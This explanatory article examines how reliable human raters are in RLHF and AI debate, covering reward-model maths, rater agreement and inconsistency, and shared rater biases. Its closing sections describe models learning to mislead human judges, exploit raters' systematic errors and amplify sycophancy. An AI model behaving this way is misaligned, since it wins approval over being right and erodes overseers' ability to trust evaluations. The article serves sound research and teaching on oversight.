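# How reliable are human raters in debate and preference-based oversight of AI systems?

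## How human judgements are used to train and check AI systems

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems use thousands of human judgements to train and evaluate their models. The people who make these judgements are called raters, labellers or annotators. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, or follows an argument between two AI systems and picks the winner. Choices between answers are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known when OpenAI credited it in the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Arguments between AI systems are part of a proposed method called debate, which researchers have so far mostly studied in experiments.

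Developers use human judgements to train AI systems because they cannot write down exactly what they want. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a higher reward, which somebody has to define. In a video game, the score is often good enough, but there is no formula for "a helpful answer". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of hand-written substitutes going wrong, such as agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. Comparisons are also much easier to give than demonstrations, since a rater can recognise a good answer without being able to write one.

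### From a preference label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), describes the standard method, which dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers start with a language model that has learned only to continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", such a model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" They first train it on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply. Then they have it produce two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater to choose the one they prefer. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

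A label records only part of the rater's judgement. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", and the developers reduced this to A or B before training. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since a rater given two wrong answers picks the less bad one.

Next, developers turn the labels into a number. They take a language model, replace its text output with a single score, and call the result a reward model. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

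$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ over all the labels. The formula has one score per answer and no term for who did the rating, so it treats a disagreement between two raters as noise.

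Suppose a user asks whether a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads in a row. Answer A says no. Answer B argues, fluently and at length, that it is. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, which implies a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. A rater who shares the common intuition that tails is "due" picks B.

The fitting step now raises B's score and lowers A's, each in proportion to the probability that the formula had given to the opposite choice, 0.73. With a step size of one, which is far larger than in practice but keeps the arithmetic simple, A drops to 0.27 and B rises to 0.73. The chance that the formula gives A falls from 73% to 39%, so a single wrong label has reversed the order. A correct label would have moved each score by only 0.27. The wrong label moves them 2.7 times as far because the formula had given it a lower probability, and this ratio would be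 larger if A had started further ahead. In a real reward model, all answers share the same parameters, so the wrong label can also slightly raise the scores of other answers that resemble B.

Correct labels from other raters can offset a wrong one. If 100 raters judge this pair and 30 get it wrong, the best-fitting lead for A is $\log(70/30)$, about 0.85, so A still scores higher. If 60 get it wrong, the lead is $\log(40/60)$, about −0.41, so B scores higher. A hundred thousand raters who err at the same rate would produce the same −0.41. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make, though it does reduce the effect of scattered mistakes.

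In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers hold this back with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the trained model $\pi$. The second measures how far its answers have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. So if the starting model gave the two coin answers equally often, then after the wrong label and with $\beta = 1$, B is 1.6 times as likely as the other answer at the optimum. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about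 100 times as likely, although the scores differ by the same amount, less than half a point, in both cases. The harm from a bad label therefore depends a good deal on how hard developers optimise afterwards.

InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts and then scored answers to about 31,000 others. No rater needs to look at the answers in this last step, which saves labour but means the reward model's mistakes can go unnoticed. Some newer algorithms, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model, but they learn from the same labels and so are affected by the same flaws in them.

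### Debate, consultancy and direct question answering

These methods depend on raters being able to tell which answer is better, but often nobody can, at least not by reading. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds work on this problem. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of computer code, where people may be unable to tell from the text whether or how a program will run.

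*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines debate as a game in which two AI debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater is trained to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

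Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge, who likes warm weather, leans towards Bali. The first debater then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of objections to its end, rather than compare the two places in full. But each of the last two statements changed the judge's mind, so stopping the debate at the wrong moment would have produced the wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues therefore want the exchange to continue until one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind and resigns.

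When debaters take turns, the second speaker can respond to the first, and nobody can answer the last statement. If both debaters write before seeing what the other wrote, neither has these advantages within a round. In either version, the judge's verdict is the reward. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most of the debates, much as a reward model replaces raters in RLHF. Their hopes for debate depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

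To test debate, experimenters use questions whose answers they know and assign the debaters opposite sides, so that one of them defends the truth. They compare the results with two baselines. In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and chooses without help. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The arguments helped if judges do better with debate than alone, and having an opponent helped if they do better with debate than with consultancy.

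When debate beats consultancy, part of the gap may come from how the adviser's answer is assigned rather than from the benefit of having an opponent. If the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, however capable the adviser is. An adviser free to pick its own answer might be right far more often.

### Who the raters are

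Many paid raters are contractors who work through data companies. In the typical purchase Lambert describes, the buyer and vendor agree on a long document of instructions that covers priorities and corner cases, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. A small contract costs roughly $500,000. One human preference label costs on the order of a dollar, and sometimes more than ten. The worker receives only part of that dollar, but even the full amount would cover just three minutes of work at $20 an hour, which is little time to check a page of unfamiliar argument.

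Crowdworkers sign up on open platforms and take tasks as they become available. The largest recent data set on how well they make safety-related judgements comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They recruited 416 raters through the platform Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements, about 86 per person. Raters saw one item at a time and reported their confidence on a five-point scale, while the software recorded how long they took. Ordinary preference labels may not include confidence or time taken. The system card (a model's published safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentions using crowdworkers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which workers try to provoke bad behaviour. The passage is reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such provisions. Anthropic's July 2026 system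 card for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowdworkers.

For mathematics and programming, buyers want people who know the subject. Such people are scarce, and Lambert says buyers must book their work weeks ahead.

Ordinary users are the cheapest raters. They click a thumb up or down under a reply, or choose between two replies that a chatbot shows side by side. Arena, a public website, lets visitors compare two anonymous models, with the option to call a tie. Users know what they wanted from the answer, which a contractor often has to guess. But they have no instructions and no duty to check anything. The choice can also be close to meaningless. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him in which the two replies were nearly the same. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to compare models.

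It also matters whether the rater wrote the question. A contractor may hold a conversation with the model and then rate its replies, and a model can learn to flatter the person it is talking to. Lambert credits OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with asking whether someone else should therefore do the rating. Using a separate rater makes multi-turn conversations hard to collect, because the next turn depends on which reply the rater preferred.

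### What people still judge in 2026

Much of the training signal no longer comes from people. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, developers reward correctness directly. Elsewhere, an AI judge can compare answers for less than a cent per label. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", the early large-scale case, a language model compares two answers against a written principle and supplies the preference label. Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt that an AI judge marks off.

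According to Lambert, AI-written text has largely replaced human writing in the first stage of training, where the model learns to reply. Academic studies find that AI preference labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, while people still write the tests and establish the correct answers. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the proportions of human and AI work for the latest models.

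Lambert seems to understate human bias in his rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. His own chapter on preference data lists sycophancy and preferences for length and certain formatting among the biases in such data, and many raters share them. An AI judge can pick up these biases too, because it has usually had the same kind of training.

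People have also moved into writing the principles behind constitutional AI, auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*. AISI expects that when AI systems work on their own, automated filters will do the first check and a person will confirm any costly intervention. That person would have to stay alert for rare problems in a stream of material that is nearly all fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that the more training relies on AI feedback, the less human feedback can serve as a reliable corrective.

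There is some evidence that human raters still add something to AI judgement. Across 3,957 test items, Shi and colleagues found that committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They chose tasks that models found hard, so this near-tie is weak evidence about judging in general. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items. Human and AI errors were also less correlated (0.41) than the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), which suggests that a few people are a better check on an AI model than a second model is. Always choosing correctly between the committee and Sonnet would have given 78.0% accuracy, but the methods the researchers tried for making that choice produced no gain on average.

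The value of human judgements in training and checking AI systems depends on whether raters agree with each other, whether they would give the same verdicts a week later, and whether they are right when they agree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on the hard, open-ended tasks of AI safety research. It also matters whether a confident tone or a skilful debater can sway raters, and whether someone can deliberately corrupt the judgements by recruiting raters who vote together or by planting falsehoods where honest raters will look things up.

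## Agreement between raters and what it leaves out

Developers rarely have an answer key for the questions they give raters, so they often have two people judge the same pairs of answers and measure how often they choose the same one. This share is called raw agreement. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the pairs on average, so 73% agreement is only 23 percentage points above chance.

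Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater chose at random, in the same proportions as their actual choices. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters choose the left-hand answer half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23/0.5, or 0.46. Researchers use Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters. For rating scales they use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "slightly better" and "much better" less than a disagreement about which answer is better.

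Kappa is misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0, because when one rater accepts everything, the agreement expected by chance equals the raw agreement. For this reason, *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI judges that favour their own output, also reports raw agreement among its three human raters, who all agreed 81% of the time.

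Neither measure gives the raters' accuracy. To get from agreement to accuracy, one has to assume something about their errors. Suppose every question has a right answer, and two raters are each right with probability $a$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $a \approx 0.84$. Both raters are then right on about 70% of the pairs and both wrong on fewer than 3%. (The equation has a second solution, 0.16, for two raters who are nearly always wrong.)

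The 84% figure has no basis if the raters' errors aren't independent. Exactly one rater is right on each of the 27% of pairs where they disagree, but they could both be right or both be wrong on all of the other 73%, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. Raters can agree on a wrong answer when they share a false belief, such as that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads.

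### How often labellers agree

Kaufmann and colleagues collect the figures from OpenAI's early work on RLHF. In the earliest experiments, people picked the best of four texts. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. For a later project on summaries, they gave labellers detailed instructions and feedback and kept in touch with them. Researchers then agreed with labellers 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

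Agreement among the researchers hardly improved over these years. Two people picking at random from four texts would agree 25% of the time, so if the choices were evenly spread, 60% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.47, almost the same kappa as for 73% agreement with two texts. Agreement between researchers and labellers did improve, from a kappa of 0.17 or 0.28 to 0.54, but that only shows labellers had learned to choose as the researchers would. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also selected labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers, which probably raised the 72.6%.

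Recent figures are similar. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, each compared by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.43 overall, and higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35). In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students reached nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs.

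The rubrics paper mistakenly treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and so counts its own model's 65.7% as close to the best possible. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. A program that always named the majority's choice would, on average, match a single expert on all of the unanimous pairs and two-thirds of the others, or about 86% overall. Two noisy raters agree with each other less often than either agrees with a good summary of their judgments, so their agreement rate doesn't cap what a model can reach.

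Agreement also depends on whether raters may call a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared in-house annotators who had several rounds of training with annotators hired from the general public. Each group judged 209 pairs of answers, marking the first answer as better than the second, the same or worse. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other did not. Training seems to have affected when raters called a tie far more than which answer they preferred.

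AI annotators agree with each other more often than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP*. This agreement is at most indirect evidence about human judgement. It also doesn't show that the AI labels are better, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. Claude Sonnet and Gemini, for example, made correlated errors.

### Why raters disagree

Public data sets usually give one combined label per pair, which hides disagreement between raters. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two of these data sets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if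 raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find the causes, they read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and drew up ten categories. Three of them then sorted another 50 pairs from each set into these categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

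| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

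Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater mistakes. The table only partly supports this. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. If one rater spots a false statement in the longer answer and another misses it, their disagreement can look like a dispute about length, especially when the researchers miss the statement too. Even with this method, they found errors in a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements. Their sorting of the disagreements was also only moderately reliable, with a kappa just under 0.6.

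Their experiments with reward models are more convincing. They trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict scores on the five-point scale, using combined labels. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when the raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 points when most raters had called the pair a tie. So the model treated a divided pair as having a fairly clear winner, and a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to give the answers that one group of raters prefers. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number.

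### The same rater, asked again

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgement on the same item, or a close copy of it, at another time. It helps interpret agreement between raters. Suppose every rater, when shown a given pair of answers, chooses answer A 80% of the time, depending on mood and attention. Two different raters would then agree 68% of the time, and so would one rater judging the pair twice. Lasting differences between people show up only when raters agree with themselves more often than with each other.

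Few studies of preference labels measure whether raters make the same choice when they judge a pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Labels of "slightly better" were the least stable, and the researchers left them out when they tested their models. The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. But 68% is no higher than the usual agreement between different people, so raters' inconsistency with themselves could explain much of the disagreement in such data.

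*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the opposite pattern when annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. Their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again much later, in reverse order, but they agreed only modestly with each other, with chance-corrected scores of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Although the task didn't measure preferences, the result shows that people can each apply a consistent standard and still disagree, perhaps because they interpret "similar in meaning" differently.

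How a question is asked also changes the answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the instructions lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Its own study, with ten annotators and 650 items, found a drop of about 0.07. Kaufmann and colleagues mention work showing that scoring answers one by one reveals different preferences from ranking them.

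Averages over many raters are far more stable than individual ratings. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and compared the preferences each half implied, finding a reliability of about 0.97. Reliability can be this high even when individual raters agree only weakly. If any two raters' scores correlate at only 0.25, the averages of two groups of 100 raters will correlate at 0.97. High reliability also doesn't rule out mistakes that most people make, because a second group of similar raters would make them too.

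### Whether raters have a preference to report

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. When asked again months later, many give an answer almost unrelated to their first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many preference labels are answers of this kind. They distinguish four kinds of label: a non-attitude, where the rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it; a constructed preference, which the rater makes up on the spot from whatever stands out; a measurement artifact, such as a misread question; and a genuine preference.

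Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing data sets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators rated how harmful 150 prompts were, also out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meaning that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The median inconsistency rate per rater was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

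The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. A robustness check in the appendix, using the same similarity threshold, found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%), and the paper does not explain why this is so far above 20%. The search matched pairs by prompt, and two different answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores. Of the 135 conflicts with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical answers, and 44 of those came from the same model.

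Those 44 cases are real contradictions, some of them striking. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

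The researchers could not observe what the raters were thinking, however, and carelessness would produce much the same numbers. Several of the published examples pair a high score with exactly 50, which a careless rater might well enter. The sorting was also partly circular, because one of its criteria was whether the content gave any basis for a preference, and greetings count as giving none. Since the 44 were chosen for being inconsistent, they can't show how often raters contradict themselves.

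In PluriHarms, the 673 observations came from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, yet annotators' scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those observations. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was worse than the other, and annotators got the order clearly wrong in 7.9% of observations.

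But the headline figure of 36% includes those four pairs, where raters should have given different scores. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from people correctly rating the worse prompt clearly higher. Without these, the share falls to about 20%, which is still a lot of inconsistency but makes the typical rater look much less erratic.

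### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The paper's most quoted result, that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, is based on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Most raters had ratios below 1, meaning their ratings within themes varied less than expected by chance.

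Annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the rest. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency ratio and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their mistakes bias the result in one direction instead of cancelling out.

Another explanation is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who scores two harmless questions about privacy at 10 and two dangerous ones at 90 will have a high variance on that theme, while someone who scores all four at 90 will have none. Removing annotators with high variance can therefore exclude people who tell prompts apart and keep the stricter raters. This would raise the harm scores even if every annotator were consistent from one day to the next.

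The 18.6% figure also appears to be wrong. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7.3%). The paper's figure matches only the sum of the two, about 18.7%, which includes the effect of removing the *consistent* raters. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore changes the verdict on about one prompt in nine, rather than the paper's "nearly one prompt in five". Some of those flips might also happen after removing a random half of the annotators, a comparison the paper doesn't report.

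None of this refutes the main argument that developers should check whether people have a stable preference before combining their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would cost only $250 on a $5,000 job with 10,000 labels. The researchers found that age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so screening raters by background is no substitute for repeating items. Repeats would not reveal a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while the developer means "informative".

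### Noise, legitimate difference or no preference

HelpSteer2 treated disagreement as noise and left the pairs with the most disagreement out of its public version. This makes sense when a question has a correct answer. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of numbers, meaning a number whose powers run through the whole group. One answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and does not solve the problem. A rater who prefers that answer is mistaken, so a developer loses nothing by outvoting them.

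The best example of legitimate disagreement between raters, from *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is over when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, dates only from 1963. Both answers are reasonable, and which one comes to mind may depend on where a person grew up. A good answer would mention both dates, but a majority vote would teach a model to give only one.

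Chua and colleagues also tried to measure how common this is. They had 20 Malaysians mark AI answers to 107 local questions as acceptable or not, with three answers and three raters per question. On 85 questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers. This is weak evidence, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of the questions. The case for legitimate difference therefore depends on the reasons people gave, some of which reflect coherent local or practical points of view.

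The "Hello" ratings are the clearest case of a missing preference. A rater with a settled view of that reply would not give it 10 on one day and 100 on another, so there is no error to correct or minority opinion to protect. A developer can only discard the labels or ask a better question.

Each of the three accounts is correct for some pairs. Retesting can separate the third from legitimate difference, because people with no preference won't repeat their choices the way people with a real difference of opinion will. But it can't separate legitimate difference from error, because misconceptions are stable too, and someone who believes that tails is due will still believe it next week. To tell these two apart, somebody has to know the right answer, or at least know that there is one.

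### Why random mistakes do little harm

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate. They trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public sets of preference labels, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and data set kept at least 88% of their best accuracy, and the worst combination kept 79%. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong.

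That is a little generous, since guessing already gives 50%. A model whose best accuracy is 70% and which keeps 79% of it is right 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin. Still, most of the models held up well, and the arithmetic explains why. If a share $q$ of raters prefer answer A, and each label has a probability $p$ of being swapped, the share of labels for A becomes

$$q' = p + (1-2p)\,q$$

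With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, this is 0.66, so answer A still wins. Given enough data, random swaps can shrink a lead but can't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. When Shen and colleagues added noise, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without crossing it. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ranked higher, so it barely changes. But the smaller lead weakens later training. In this example A's lead in reward falls from 2.2 to 0.66, which for that pair has the same effect as making the penalty $\beta$ about three times as large.

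All of this depends on the swaps being random. Take 1,000 pairs, of which 300 set a confident wrong answer against a plain correct one. If raters make 300 mistakes at random, about 70% of the labels for every kind of pair are still correct, so most labels still favor the correct answer. If they instead make all 300 mistakes on the pairs with a confident wrong answer, the overall error rate is still 30%, but the reward model learns to prefer confident wrong answers. Testing the model on further labels from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same mistake.

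## Errors that raters share and how training exploits them

A systematic error is one that many raters make on the same kind of question. The reward model learns this error no matter how many labels a developer collects.

Raters can share many of their errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students whether computer programs were correct and compared their verdicts with the results of thorough tests. The correlation between a student's verdict and the truth was 0.49. If the students' errors had been independent, the correlation between any two students' verdicts would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. It was 0.63, so they must often have made the same mistakes. The average verdict of enough students would have matched the truth almost perfectly if their errors had been independent, but with these figures its correlation with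 the truth can't exceed 0.49/√0.63, or about 0.62, however many students take part.

The way the students checked programs probably explains much of this. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 test cases per program, all of them simple. Everyone who tests this way will accept a program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones. Wen and colleagues found that a rule accepting any program that passes the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two students.

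### How a bias in the labels becomes a habit of the model

Judge hacking occurs when an AI system wins approval by exploiting its judges' systematic errors instead of being right. Ordinary training can produce this behavior from a small bias in the judges, even if the system doesn't intend it.

Training can turn a rater bias that few developers would notice into one they would notice in the chatbot. Suppose raters who see two equally good answers pick the longer one 55% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer higher by $\log(55/45)$, or 0.20. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a long answer by $\exp(0.20/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is again the drift penalty. If the starting model wrote long answers half the time, the trained model writes them 55% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 88% with $\beta = 0.1$.

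Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for how far training spreads a trait. They apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the notation used here, the share of answers with the trait changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over the others. The trait spreads if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model almost never shows the trait, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and there is little for training to amplify.

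The exponential in $m_1$ also means that a trait can spread even when the reward model scores it slightly lower on average. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0.4 higher than a correction, and the tenth is so grovelling that it scores 4 lower. Agreeing answers then score 0.04 lower on average, but with $\beta = 1$ their share still rises from 50% to 57%, because training drops the grovelling answers and keeps the others.

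Sometimes a trained model exploits only errors that its reward model makes and people don't. Wen and colleagues mention a 2017 system that learned to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality by writing summaries that anyone could see were barely readable. When the reward model has learned an error that people also make, the developer's usual check of reading a few outputs may fail, because developers can make the same error.

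### What raters tend to favour

Researchers have known for years that raters tend to prefer longer answers. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment (Singhal and colleagues) in which developers trained a model on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and it learned to write longer answers of lower quality. The preference looks small in recent data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length, positive sentiment and politeness each had a limited influence on the choice. Even a slight preference is a concern, because hard optimisation can turn it into a strong habit in the model.

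Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, which takes more words. A preference label doesn't record whether the rater valued the added information or was just impressed by the length.

Some reward models now favour concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. One, built on the older DeBERTa model, recognised the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Among these four, a model from AllenAI had the largest gap, at 81.2% for concise solutions and 56.2% for verbose ones. This is at best indirect evidence about raters, because the developers of these models may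 have corrected for length.

Raters also favor answers that sound confident. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers when these sound assertive. A model can easily sound assertive, just as it can easily write a longer answer, but a rater has to check the facts to know whether the confidence is justified. Style can also sway debate judges.

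Raters also favour answers that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Raters may favor answers that agree with the user for at least two reasons. They may think it kinder to support the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and prefer the answer that seems true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person always shares the user's views. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers would reduce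 the bias, but it wouldn't help with misconceptions that most people hold.

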